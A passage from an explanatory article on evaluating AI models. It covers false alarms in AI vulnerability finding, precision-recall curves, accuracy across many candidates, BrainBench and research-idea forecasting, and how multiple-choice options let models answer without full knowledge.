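A showcase of a model's finds includes its correct flags but leaves out its false alarms. Anthropic reported 89% agreement between Mythos's severity ratings and those of security contractors. However, *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026) objects that nobody can tell whether the showcased examples are representative without knowing how often the unfiltered output was wrong.

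Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) is the most careful review of the public evidence. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organizations rose to 262% above its 2025 baseline in May, just after Mythos arrived. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in usage credits, so the rise could reflect more searching rather than a more capable model. In curl, a widely used and heavily audited piece of software, Mythos found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos found more than earlier tools had.

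Epoch AI concludes that the practical gain in finding flaws is unclear, and that Mythos's advantage probably lies more in fewer false alarms and better judgments of severity. At a low base rate, these improvements provide most of the benefit. For the detector from the start of this section, with one function in 100 faulty, raising the true-positive rate from 82% to 100% would lift precision from 4.3% to 5.2%. Halving the false-positive rate instead would lift it to 8.3%.

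A published "false positive rate" can mean either the share of warnings that are false or the share of sound functions that are flagged. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks saw a "false positive rate" of about 30% with Mythos and other frontier models. This almost certainly means that 30% of the warnings were false, because flagging 30% of all sound functions would have produced far more warnings than the company could handle. The precision was therefore probably about 70%, which is good for a search through real code.

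### When false alarms are cheap

Warnings can be worth checking even when precision is low. A check is worthwhile if the chance that the warning is real, multiplied by the value of a real find, exceeds the cost of the check. If a check costs $50 and finding a flaw is worth $10,000, checking breaks even at a precision of 0.5%.

Li and colleagues spent more than 150 hours checking 355 warnings by hand, or about 25 minutes each, including the time to work out why the false ones were false. Suppose an engineer needs 25 minutes per warning, and the detector with an AUC of 0.90 scans 10,000 functions, 100 of them faulty.

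| | Strict threshold (1% false positives) | Loose threshold (18% false positives) |
|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 30 | 82 |
| False alarms | 99 | 1,807 |
| Hours of checking | 54 | 787 |
| Hours per fault found | 1.8 | 9.6 |

The looser threshold finds 52 more faults but adds 733 hours of checking, about 14 hours for each additional fault, which is well above the average of 9.6 hours. That would be worth the time for a program that controls a power station, but probably not for a video game. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues argue that every threshold implies a judgment about how much errors matter. Here, a team that picks the looser threshold is judging that finding another fault is worth about 14 hours of an engineer's time.

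If a program can do the check in one minute, each additional fault takes only 34 minutes of computer time. This is possible for some flaws. For example, if a warning says that a certain input will crash a program, a computer can test it by running the program on that input. Epoch AI suggests that this partly explains Mythos's low number of false alarms, since demonstrating a flaw also confirms it. But a missing permission check doesn't crash anything, so it is harder to confirm automatically. Discarding every unconfirmed warning also lowers the true-positive rate, because some of those warnings describe real flaws that the model failed to demonstrate.

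False alarms can also take less work to dismiss than you would expect from their number, because they often have a common cause. Of CodeQL's 6,345 warnings on that one project, 4,827 came from the developers' habit of leaving out a certain check that they know isn't needed. Once an engineer understands this, they can dismiss all of those warnings. Antaeus similarly drops recurring warnings automatically, which removed 25% of its false alarms and none of its real finds.

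The method with the lowest model fees can become the most expensive once human checking is included. Armillotta and colleagues estimate that showing Opus 4.7 one function at a time cost about $4 in fees per flaw found, compared with $27 for Antaeus and $58 for the Opus 4.7 agent. If a person spends 25 minutes checking each warning, the function-by-function method needs about 115 hours per flaw, compared with 74 for the agent and 42 for Antaeus.

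Armillotta and colleagues expect AI to speed up checking, cutting investigations from hours to minutes. They may be right, but the steps after checking still take time. By May 22, 2026, Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for securing software with Mythos, had produced 23,019 candidate flaws. It had reported 1,596 of them to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 97. We can't calculate precision from these numbers, because an unreported candidate may still be real.

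None of this helps much when the false alarm is about a person. An engineer can dismiss a false warning about a function and lose only time. If a face classifier wrongly flags a man, he may suffer before anyone checks, and the check itself would invade his privacy.

### Precision-recall curves

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall (the true-positive rate) at every threshold. It leaves out the fault-free functions that the detector correctly clears. When faults are rare, these are the great majority of functions, and they make an ROC curve look good.

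Suppose two detectors each catch 80% of faults, one with a false-positive rate of 1% and the other with 2%. Their points on an ROC curve are only 0.01 apart, and a reader could easily take them for the same point. But if one function in 100 is faulty, their precisions are 45% and 29%, an obvious difference on a precision-recall curve. Precision-recall curves are therefore useful for comparing detectors on the same data, if the data have about the same base rate as the real task.

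The precision-recall curve is much less useful for comparing results across datasets, because it changes with the base rate even when the detector stays the same. Each base-rate column in the first table above belongs to a different curve. For a detector with an AUC of 0.90, the area under the precision-recall curve is about 0.90 on a balanced set, 0.20 when one function in 100 is faulty, and 0.04 when one in 1,000 is. The chance level also changes, because a detector that flags functions at random has a precision equal to the base rate. An area of 0.20 is therefore far above chance (0.01) when one function in 100 is faulty, but well below chance (0.50) on a balanced set.

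If a tester publishes the true-positive and false-positive rates at a few thresholds, readers can calculate precision for their own base rate. They can't do this from the area under a precision-recall curve, even if the tester also reports the test set's base rate.

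## From choosing between two to choosing among many

To find the one faulty function among a hundred, a model has to score it above all 99 sound ones. A model that correctly picks the faulty function over a sound one in 90% of pairs does this far less than 90% of the time.

Suppose exactly one of $m$ candidates is right. The scores of wrong candidates follow a standard normal distribution, and the right one's score follows the same curve shifted up by d-prime ($d'$). If the model picks the highest score, it picks the right candidate with probability

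$$P(m) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \varphi(x-d')\,\Phi(x)^{m-1}\,dx,$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard normal curve and $\Phi(x)$ is the share of it below $x$. In words, take a score $x$ that the right candidate might get, multiply its likelihood by the chance that all $m-1$ wrong candidates score lower, and add up the results over every possible $x$. *Methods to integrate multinormals and compute classification measures* (2020) gives a more general version that also covers distributions of unequal width.

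| Pairwise accuracy | 4 candidates | 10 candidates | 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | 57% | 36% | 9% |
| 81.4% | 63% | 43% | 13% |
| 90% | 78% | 61% | 26% |
| 99% | 97% | 94% | 77% |
| Chance (50%) | 25% | 10% | 1% |

With four candidates, accuracy is 78%, higher than the 73% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) you would get if the three comparisons were independent. They aren't, because the right candidate has the same score in all of them. If it outscores one wrong candidate, its score is probably high, so it will probably outscore the others too. With a hundred candidates, accuracy is 26%, close to the 30% of faults that the same detector catches at a 1% false-positive rate. Both tasks require the right item to outscore nearly all the wrong ones.

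### What the formula takes for granted

The drop in accuracy depends heavily on how the scores are distributed. A model with 90% pairwise accuracy finds the right candidate among a hundred about 57% of the time if the right candidates' scores spread twice as widely as the wrong ones', but only about 5% of the time if they spread half as widely.

Slavutsky and Benjamini (2020), in *Predicting Classification Accuracy When Adding New Unobserved Classes*, discuss a rule that doesn't need normal distributions. For each question, let $C$ be the chance that the right answer outscores a randomly drawn wrong one. The average of $C$ over all questions is the pairwise accuracy, and

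$$P(m) = \text{average of } C^{\,m-1}.$$

Two models can both have a pairwise accuracy of 90% but perform very differently with more candidates, so a tester who has only the pairwise accuracy can't tell them apart. If $C$ is 0.9 on every question for the first model, its accuracy falls to 39% with ten candidates and to almost zero with a hundred. If the second model always ranks the right answer first on 80% of questions and is at chance on the rest, it still gets about 80% right with a hundred candidates.

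Both formulas also assume that the wrong candidates are independent random draws and that the model scores each one separately, as *Extrapolating Expected Accuracies for Large Multi-Class Problems* (2017) explains. If many wrong candidates are near-copies, a model that beats one usually beats the rest, so accuracy falls more slowly than the formulas predict. It falls faster if someone picked the extra candidates for their plausibility. The model also can't pick the right answer if it isn't among the candidates.

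### BrainBench

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) bases the claim in its title on a two-choice test. The benchmark, BrainBench, uses 200 abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. Neuroscientists wrote a second version of each abstract with the same background and methods but different results. For example, they swapped the roles of two brain regions or changed "decreases" to "increases". The task is to pick the real abstract from each pair.

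The researchers didn't ask the models for an answer. They measured each abstract's perplexity, which is how surprising the text is to the model:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right).$$

Here $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability the model assigns to the $i$-th of $t$ tokens (words or pieces of words), given the tokens before it. The abstract with the lower perplexity counts as the model's choice.

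Fifteen models, all from 2022 and 2023, averaged 81.4%. The 171 neuroscientists who took the test averaged 63.4%. Their average rose to 66.2% when each item counted only answers from the fifth of respondents who rated their own expertise on it highest. Models with 7 billion parameters scored about the same as much larger ones.

These scores show that the models were much better than the experts at recognizing the real abstract, but it is less clear that they were better at predicting results. A scientist who predicts an experiment's result has only the background and the method. A BrainBench test-taker also sees the true result, next to a false one written by someone who knew the truth. The false version could contain traces of the editing that make it easier to spot, as can happen with wrong options in a multiple-choice test. The background may also hint at the true result, because whoever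 wrote it already knew that result.

Luo and colleagues ran several checks:

- They gave the models only the sentences with altered results. Accuracy fell sharply, so awkward wording within those sentences can't explain most of the score.
- They mixed in sentences from other abstracts in the same subfield. Accuracy fell again, but less than with no context at all. Some of the benefit of context therefore comes from neuroscience text in general and not from the details of the study.
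- They looked for signs that the models had memorized the abstracts and found none. This check was weak, because it also found no clear signs for papers known to be in the training data.
- They trained small models from scratch on neuroscience papers from 2002 to 2022, which rules out memorization of the 2023 abstracts. The smallest, with 124 million parameters, matched the experts at 63%, as *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge* (2024) also reports. The largest, with 774 million, reached 72%.

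Memorization is therefore an unlikely explanation, but these checks don't rule out the possibility that the real result simply fits better with the rest of the finished abstract. The instructions for alterations warned against edits that the remaining text would expose, and reviewers checked for them. However, perplexity is calculated over the whole abstract, including text after the first altered result, which a scientist predicting an experiment would not have. In some cases a model gave the false version a higher probability at the first altered word, and the real version became more probable only later in the text.

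In a follow-up experiment, reported in *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024) trained models on neuroscience papers with all the characters in reverse order, then tested them on reversed BrainBench abstracts. These models did as well as models trained on normal text, and the largest beat the experts. This suggests that they didn't need to read the method first and work out what would follow from it.

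But this doesn't show that they relied on superficial cues, because reversed text contains the same information. In *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove that a perfect model would assign a text the same probability in either direction. They also identify flaws in the earlier experiment, such as its use of a separate tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) for reversed text. With these flaws fixed, models trained on forward and reversed text still performed similarly. The finding is compatible with both real knowledge of neuroscience and sensitivity to edited text.

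Experiments can also turn out in more than two ways. In the normal model, 81.4% accuracy on pairs corresponds to 63% with four possible results and 43% with ten. These figures are rough because versions of the same abstract share most of their text, so their scores aren't independent. Luo and colleagues describe the binary choice as a first step and suggest that future models could generate a set of possible results and judge how likely each is.

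*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau et al., 2026) came closer to real prediction, with 405 questions about experiments published after March 2025. About 60% of the questions required a written answer or a number, and the rest offered three or four options. Fifteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, scored between 14% and 26%, and human experts scored about 20%. The questions also covered physics, chemistry and other areas of biology, so the format can't explain the whole difference from BrainBench. But when the researchers removed the options from the multiple-choice questions, nearly every family of models became less accurate on the same experiments.

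The models' confidence was also less useful than on BrainBench, where models were more likely to be right when the difference in perplexity was larger. On *SciPredict*, models were right about 20% of the time however confident they said they were. The experts were better at judging which outcomes they could predict. They were right about 5% of the time when they considered an outcome unpredictable without the experiment, and about 80% when they considered it very predictable.

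### Picking the better research idea

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) used pairs of competing methods from AI papers rather than altered texts. One pair, for example, might be two ways of getting past a chatbot's safeguards. They described each method without its results, and the task was to predict which one had won on most of the paper's benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool that searched for earlier papers. On 1,585 newer pairs, this system was right 77% of the time.

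The comparison with people used 45 difficult pairs about language processing and 25 researchers, five for each topic. The system got 64.4% right (29 pairs), against 48.9% (22 pairs) for the majority vote of the five experts. With so few pairs, the system's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 77%. The best experts on each topic together got 60% (27 pairs), but this overstates their accuracy because they were selected by their scores on these same pairs. The experiment is decent evidence that experts find this task very hard, but weaker evidence of how much better the system is.

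Wen and colleagues also report that off-the-shelf models did no better than random guessing, but this finding depends on how they scored the answers. They showed each pair in both orders and counted an answer as right only if the model chose the better idea both times. Guessing separately each time would score 25%, while guessing once per pair and repeating the choice would score 50%. GPT-4.1 without the extra training scored about 52%. If it chose the same idea in both orders on, say, 80% of pairs, it was right on 65% of those, well above chance. In that case, training may have raised the score partly by making the model more consistent.

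The system doesn't seem to depend on a single shortcut. The researchers tested 289 features, such as whether an idea was more mathematical or more specialized. On average, the system was right 81.3% of the time when a feature favored the winning idea and 68.5% of the time when it favored the losing one, so it apparently makes some use of these features but still does fairly well when they favor the wrong idea.

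The final test used 33 pairs built from unpublished ideas, about half of them written by an AI model. Each pair consisted of a new idea and an existing baseline, and researchers had implemented the ideas to see whether they worked. The system got 21 pairs right (63.6%). This test is the closest to real use because the results weren't online, but 33 pairs are too few to rule out a true accuracy of 50%.

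In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (May 2026), Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan built a larger dataset of 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards, reserved 869 for testing and used the same scoring rule. Training raised the accuracy of a small open model, Qwen3-8B, from about 20% to 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without this training. The trained Qwen3-8B got 71% of the pairs with close results right and about 85% of the others.

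The test ideas came from the same years as the training ideas, so the 77.1% doesn't measure how well the model forecasts later research. On 705 newer pairs from fields outside language processing, the same model scored 46%, level with GPT-5, and the best trained version scored 49%. Both are well above the 25% from coin tosses but no better than picking one idea blindly and sticking with it. On the pairs from Wen and colleagues, the best version scored 67.5%, above the untrained GPT-4.1 but below the 77% scored by the system they had trained for those pairs. So some of what the models learn transfers, but a lab can't expect a score of 77% on its own ideas.

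### What a 77% judge adds to a search

Suppose a lab has 100 ideas, ten of which would work, and can try only ten. If it picks at random, it will find one working idea on average. Now suppose a judge ranks the ideas and puts a working idea above a failing one 77% of the time. In the normal model, the judge's top ten will contain about 3.4 working ideas on average, and its first choice will work about 56% of the time.

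Researchers took 103 hours on average to implement one of the unpublished ideas. At that rate, the lab needs about 1,030 hours per working idea if it picks at random and about 300 if it uses the judge. The judge saves a lot of time even though about two thirds of the working ideas fall outside its top ten. If its accuracy on new ideas is closer to 64%, the top ten contain about two working ideas, and the lab needs about 520 hours for each.

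The saving could be smaller in practice. To rank 100 ideas by comparing every pair, the judge needs 4,950 comparisons, or 9,900 if it sees each pair in both orders. That is little work compared with running the experiments, but more comparisons don't correct a consistent mistake. If the judge overrates complicated ideas, they will win too often against every rival. The published pairs also contain only methods that somebody thought worth testing, whereas a pool of generated ideas may include many that nobody would try. Obvious failures would make screening easier, but polished bad ideas of a kind the judge has never seen could make it harder. Mule and colleagues suggest using their model to shortlist ideas but acknowledge they haven't measured how well this works.

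### Why proposing a good idea is another task

A judge can only rank the ideas it receives. If none of the 100 would work, even a perfect judge gives the top rank to an idea that would fail. Someone still has to come up with a working idea, and the judge's accuracy is little evidence of who can do that.

The trained judges also don't explain their choices in a way that would help with this. The best version of GPT-4.1 gave only a verdict. When Wen and colleagues trained it to write out its reasoning first, accuracy fell to 48%. Mule and colleagues got some models to reason and still choose well, but one version that scored 73% merely repeated three or four sentences before its answer. Another sometimes justified its choice by calling an idea "more recent", although the descriptions had no dates. A model can evidently learn which ideas tend to win without being able to explain what makes them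 good.

*LigBench* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) suggests a problem with using the same kind of judge to grade new ideas. Models were tested on 269 pairs of papers, and GPT-5 picked the one peer reviewers had rated higher overall 82% of the time. Its mistakes were mostly on pairs with nearly equal ratings. However, these ratings are opinions about papers and don't show which method worked better in an experiment.

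The researchers then used repeated pairwise comparisons to score ideas that models had generated. Ideas from GPT-5.2 averaged 3.97 out of 5 for overall quality. When the researchers scored 50 papers submitted to NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, the accepted ones averaged 2.55. GPT-5.2's ideas may be better than those in the accepted papers, but the researchers didn't carry them out to check. The judge may instead overrate the way a language model presents an idea, and its 82% result on pairs of human papers doesn't rule this out.

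## What a list of options gives away

A model can get a multiple-choice question right without knowing the answer. Suppose a test asks which number $x$ satisfies $x^3 + 2x = 135$ and offers 4, 5, 6 and 7. A model that can't solve the equation still has several ways to reach the right letter:

- It can guess, which works one time in four.
- It can eliminate options. An even number would make the left side even, but 135 is odd, so only 5 and 7 are possible. A guess between them works half the time.
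- It can work backward, putting each option into the equation until it finds that 125 + 10 = 135.
- It can try to solve the equation, make a mistake, get 5.2, and pick 5 because that is the nearest option.

In some tests, the right options tend to differ from the distractors in length, style or subject, so a model can learn to pick them out without using the question.

### Correcting for guesses

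Only guessing has a standard correction. Suppose a model knows a share $K$ of the answers and guesses at random among $m$ options on the rest. Its expected score is $p = K + (1-K)/m$, which gives

$$K = \frac{mp-1}{m-1}.$$

On a four-option test, correcting for guessing turns a score of 25% into 0% and a score of 70% into 60%. Schools have long made the same correction by taking off one mark for every $m-1$ wrong answers, where $m$ is the number of options per question, as Frary (1988) explains in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests*.

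The formula fails if the model can eliminate options. Take a model that knows 40% of the answers and can rule out two of the four options on each remaining question. It guesses right on half of the remaining 60%, so it scores 70%. The formula corrects this to 60%, which is still 20 points too high, because it assumes three wrong guesses for every right one, and this model makes only one wrong guess for every right one.

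False beliefs cause the opposite error. If a model knows 40% of the answers and picks a tempting distractor on the rest, it scores 40%, and the formula lowers this to 20%. A tester who has only the score can't tell whether the correction is too high or too low. Frary therefore warns against treating a corrected score as an estimate of someone's score on a fill-in-the-blank test, and says that only experiments can show how the two are related.

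The correction also can't change a ranking if every model answers every question, because $K$ then rises in step with $p$. It could change the ranking if models could leave questions blank. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) recommends this kind of negative marking along with two other methods from education. In elimination scoring, the test-taker crosses out options until it is unsure about the rest. In probability scoring, it states its confidence in each option. Either method could reveal that the model in the first example had narrowed 60% of the questions to two options, which an ordinary score doesn't show.

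*ArchitectureIQ* (2026), a benchmark that tests intuition about training neural networks, seems to support the idea that models either know the answer or guess. It posed its questions with two, three, five and ten options, and the accuracy of four models closely followed the formula for $p$ above, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The paper treats the fitted $K$ as the models' real ability.

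However, the normal model from the last section would produce almost the same curve, even though it gives every answer a score and assumes nothing is simply known or guessed. With a pairwise accuracy of 65%, it predicts about 50% with three options, 35% with five and 21% with ten. The know-or-guess formula fits these numbers with an $R^2$ of about 0.98, partly because the fit includes the trivial one-option case, where everyone scores 100%. *ArchitectureIQ* includes that case too. Yet the correction gives a $K$ of 30% from the two-option score and 12% from the ten-option score, although the underlying ability is the same.

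### Picking the answer without the question

Chandak and colleagues tested how much the options alone reveal by training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to pick the correct option without seeing the question. They trained it on each benchmark's training set, or on half of the test set if there was no training set, and tested it on items it hadn't seen. The last column of the table applies the guessing formula, which sets chance at 0% so that tests with different numbers of options can be compared.

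| Benchmark | Chance | Choices-only accuracy | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoldenSwag (everyday situations) | 25% | 93% | 91% |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects) | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level subjects) | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU (many academic subjects) | 25% | 39% | 19% |

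These results show that something in the text of the options distinguishes the right ones from the wrong ones, even on MMMU-Pro, where the classifier saw neither the question nor the image. A better classifier might separate them further, so the figures are lower limits.

The results don't prove that a model uses these differences when it can see the question. The classifier was trained on labeled examples from the same benchmark, which a model being tested shouldn't have. Without that training, Qwen3-4B got only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. Also, if a model scores 80% on MMLU-Pro with the questions, the 41% that a classifier can get without the questions may all be ones the model would have answered correctly without these differences.

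A more direct test uses contrast sets, which are pairs of questions with the same options but different right answers. With the options "the sun" and "rain", for example, one question asks what some aerosols block to lower temperatures, and the other asks which of the two increases moisture. A model that goes only by the options will pick the same one both times and get one question wrong. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber cite an earlier study that used such pairs for common-sense questions and found no model that ranked highly because of shortcuts in the options. So a benchmark can have a serious leak that doesn't explain which models do well on it.

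### How much the options add when the question is there

Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, measured what models gain from the options when they see the question too. They tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks. Some were reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer. The questions came in five presentations:

- The model sees only the options.
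- It sees the question and the options together, reasons, and picks one.
- It sees only the question, reasons, and writes its own answer.
- It sees only the question and reasons about it. The options then appear, and it has to pick a letter immediately.
- It sees a list in which "none of the above" has replaced one of the options.

The researchers call the gain from the options exploitation. Let $A_{MC}$ be a model's accuracy when it sees the question with $k$ options, and $A_{FT}$ its accuracy when it writes its own answer. Then

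$$E = \left(A_{MC} - \frac{1}{k}\right) - A_{FT}\cdot\frac{k-1}{k}.$$

Suppose a model scores 90% with four options and 60% without them. Then $E$ = (0.90 − 0.25) − 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.20. If the model had known 60% of the answers and guessed blindly on the rest, it would have scored 70% with options. It scored 90%, so the options helped it answer 20 more questions per 100 correctly than blind guessing would.

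Models with more than about 50 billion parameters generally scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher when they saw the options before reasoning, and reasoning models gained even more. Blind guessing can't explain gaps that large, because it would add only about 11 points to the score of a model that gets 55% without options.

The ranking of models by $E$ needs careful reading, though, because a low $E$ can mean that a model already answers most of the questions correctly without options. Nearly all the reasoning models scored above 90% with options, so their $E$ values differed mostly because their scores without options did. The three with the highest $E$ all had fewer than 14 billion parameters. OpenAI's o3 got 77% without options, so even a perfect score with them would have given it an $E$ of only 17 points.

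Part of the gap may also come from the grading. A computer program marked the written answers using a strict rule for numbers. If the answer key had 3.14 and a model wrote 3.1416, the program marked it wrong, although the same model could easily have picked 3.14 from a list. Raman and colleagues used only questions whose reference answers the program could handle, but it may still have rejected some correct responses.

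When a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them, it had picked the option nearest to its own wrong answer only about 23% of the time. Some other models did this much more often, including Gemma-3 12B at 86%. Picking the nearest option also makes wrong answers hard to interpret. Test designers often include a wrong option because a particular mistake leads to it, but a model may have made a different mistake and then picked that option because it was closest. The 2026 conference version of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* reports that the wrong option a model picks is often misleading about its actual error.

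Clues in the options alone don't seem to explain most of the gap either. When shown only the options, every reasoning model did better than every non-reasoning model, but even the best, Qwen3 32B, was only 13 points above chance. Most of the gap probably comes from models using the question and the options together, such as by checking each option against the question.

Multiple-choice scores were found to remain a good proxy for open-ended performance if models did all their reasoning before they saw the options. A model that then has to pick a letter immediately can match the options to its own answer, but has no chance to test them one by one.

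The comparison isn't perfect, because some models reasoned their way to the right answer and then picked the wrong letter. The researchers allowed for this by counting a question as right if the model got it right either in writing or by letter. They also subtracted what each model could get from the options alone. Even so, all but one of the models tested this way did better when they could reason with the options in view. The researchers had to leave out most reasoning models, which can't answer without reasoning and would have used the second round to examine the options. They could include Qwen3 models because a user can switch their reasoning off.

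The effect persists in newer models. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave twelve models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Pro, 2,576 four-option medical exam questions. Average accuracy was 82.3% with the options and 50.9% without them, which gives an $E$ of 19 points. Unlike Raman and colleagues, Nananukul and Kejriwal didn't remove questions that make little sense without their options, so those questions may account for some of the 19 points.

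Guessing does explain one of their results. The larger model from each developer beat the smaller one by 13.4 points without options but only 10.1 with them. If both models guess when they don't know, the smaller one guesses more often and gains more from it. With four options, this shrinks any gap by a quarter, which would reduce 13.4 points to 10.05.

### Is using the options always a fault?

Suppose the options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model that doesn't see the question could pick the soda can because it is the only drink. It could also notice that the other three are hard to recycle, infer that the question is probably about recycling, and pick the soda can. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to distinguish a harmful shortcut from a mostly harmless one. In the second case, the model answers the question as intended,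 although it has to infer the question first.

In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested twelve models on 1,000 multiple-choice items from each of three benchmarks. They showed the models either the full item or only the answer options, and tested each format with and without reasoning. All twelve models scored well above chance from the options alone. GPT-5 got 55.7% this way on ARC, a set of school science questions on which random guessing gets about 25%.

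Raman and colleagues found that reasoning models were much better than others at answering from the options alone. But their reasoning models also differed from the others in training and general ability. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger instead compared each model with and without reasoning. Reasoning significantly raised accuracy in only 15 of 36 comparisons when the model saw just the options, against at least 25 when it also saw the question. Longer reasoning added little. This cleaner comparison suggests that reasoning itself helps more with answering questions than with exploiting the list of options.

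The researchers then read 180 of the written traces that three models produced when shown only the options from ARC. Some traces relied on shallow cues, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models used facts about the options, ruled out false statements, identified what several options had in common, or tried to infer the question. When a model inferred a question, it matched the hidden one in meaning in 83% of cases where the model picked the right option and 9% of cases where it picked the wrong one. Traces that led to wrong answers were also more likely to use shallow cues.

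A written trace may not reflect how a model really reached its answer. The traces passed some standard checks. For example, the models mentioned cues that the researchers had planted, such as a duplicate option. The researchers treat the traces as soft evidence, which seems right. A model might also recover a question because it saw that question in training, although none of the inferred questions matched the original wording exactly.

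Inferring a question from its options is much harder when the question is specific. Nananukul and Kejriwal asked models to reconstruct medical questions from the options, and a second model judged whether each reconstruction tested the same thing as the original. The best model succeeded 26.8% of the time and the weakest 9.3%. The researchers use this rate as a rough measure of memorization, but acknowledge that a model could also infer a question from distinctive options.

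Models couldn't reconstruct most of the questions they answered correctly. For every model, these questions were the largest group, at 56% to 71% of the total. With the options in view, models were on average 7.4 points more accurate on the questions they could reconstruct than on the rest. Without the options, the difference was 14.5 points, so the options helped more with questions the models couldn't reconstruct.

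The shallow cues may still matter on some tests. On SuperGPQA, three models, including GPT-5 Mini, answered without reasoning and did about as well with only the options as with the full questions. Their scores on the full questions could therefore come largely from the options. When the same models reasoned first, they did clearly better with the full questions.

Whether using the options is a fault depends on what the score is supposed to show. Ruling out three false statements takes some knowledge, so elimination is acceptable if the tester wants to know whether the model can tell true from false. But users rarely supply a list that contains the right answer. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber estimate that only about 7% of requests in one collection of ChatGPT conversations asked the model to evaluate or compare something. A score that depends on elimination overstates how well the model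 would handle the other requests, even if it eliminated the options intelligently.

### "None of the above"

One proposed remedy is to make models unsure whether the right answer is listed. In *WiCkeD*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) replaced one randomly chosen option in each question of six benchmarks with "none of the above". On a four-option test, this removes the right answer from a quarter of the questions, and "none of the above" becomes the correct choice for those. Average accuracy across 18 open models fell from 70.8% to 58.5%. Qwen2.5-7B lost the most, 19.7 points, while a version of a similar Qwen model trained to reason like DeepSeek-R1 lost 7.3.

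The drop doesn't measure how much the models had been exploiting the options, because a model can also lose points by avoiding "none of the above". If a model gets 71% on a four-option test entirely from knowledge but never picks "none of the above", that habit alone would lower its score by about 18 points, or a quarter. Some of the models may have had a milder version of the habit, as some students do.

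Raman and colleagues found the opposite habit in reasoning models that saw only the options. These models picked "none of the above" 56% of the time, compared with 30% for other models, although it was right only 25% of the time. They apparently treated the question as a trick. Replacing an option with "none of the above" did make the options alone harder to exploit, cutting the reasoning models' lead over the others from 12.6 to 5.3 points.

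When reasoning models worked on the question before seeing the altered list, most scored 2 to 15 points lower than with the ordinary format. Their choices of "none of the above" weren't random. When the right answer was missing, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 picked "none of the above" 58% of the time and accepted a wrong answer the other 42%. It chose one of the other options 94% of the time when the right answer was on the list.

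The remedy doesn't work on questions that ask for the best of several acceptable answers, which make up about 20% of MMLU and its variants. If the tester deletes the best answer, the second best becomes the correct one, not "none of the above". Elhady and colleagues used a classifier to find these questions and left them unchanged. A tester who skips this step would mark some sensible answers wrong.

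### Harder distractors

MMLU-Pro was meant to be harder than MMLU. It drops many easy questions and raises the number of options from four to ten, with GPT-4 Turbo writing the additional distractors. This lowers the chance level from 25% to 10%. But Chandak and colleagues' trained classifier, which sees only the answer choices, scored 39% on MMLU and 41% on MMLU-Pro. Corrected for guessing, its accuracy rose from 19% to 34%. The added distractors may be recognizable as the work of a language model.

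The results for untrained models differ somewhat. Raman and colleagues applied the same correction and found that most models got less out of MMLU-Pro's options than MMLU's, although two Mistral models got more. The two results are compatible because a trained classifier measures how much information the options contain, while an untrained model shows how much of it a test-taker picks up unaided. Models may pick up more as they improve. Reasoning models already got more from MMLU-Pro's options than other models got from MMLU's.

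Adding distractors can also damage a test. *BenchMarker*, which uses language models to check questions against rules educators follow, found that the rewriting behind MMLU-Pro introduced implausible distractors and questions with more than one correct answer. An implausible distractor is easy to eliminate, so it adds little difficulty. A second correct answer makes the test harder for the wrong reason, because a model that knows the subject can still lose the point.

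Filtering out leaky questions can remove the clues that prompted models use but leave others in place. This happened with GoldenSwag, a subset of the older HellaSwag benchmark, made by removing questions that models could answer from the options alone. Without the question, prompted models do worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, as intended. But the trained classifier got 93% on GoldenSwag, compared with 87% on HellaSwag.

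It is better to avoid creating clues to the correct answer. In HellaSwag, people wrote the correct endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so a classifier only has to tell human writing from machine writing to find the correct ending. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber advise producing all the options the same way.

Individual questions can be repaired too. One ARC question asks what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat, and offers a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro found the answer without seeing the question by picking the only item that doesn't belong in a kitchen. When Balepur, Desai and Rudinger replaced the car engine with a gas stove, the model wrongly picked the bottle. Such a repair removes a clue from the list, but a model that sees the question can still check each option against it, because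 the right answer is still listed.

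## The same questions asked without options

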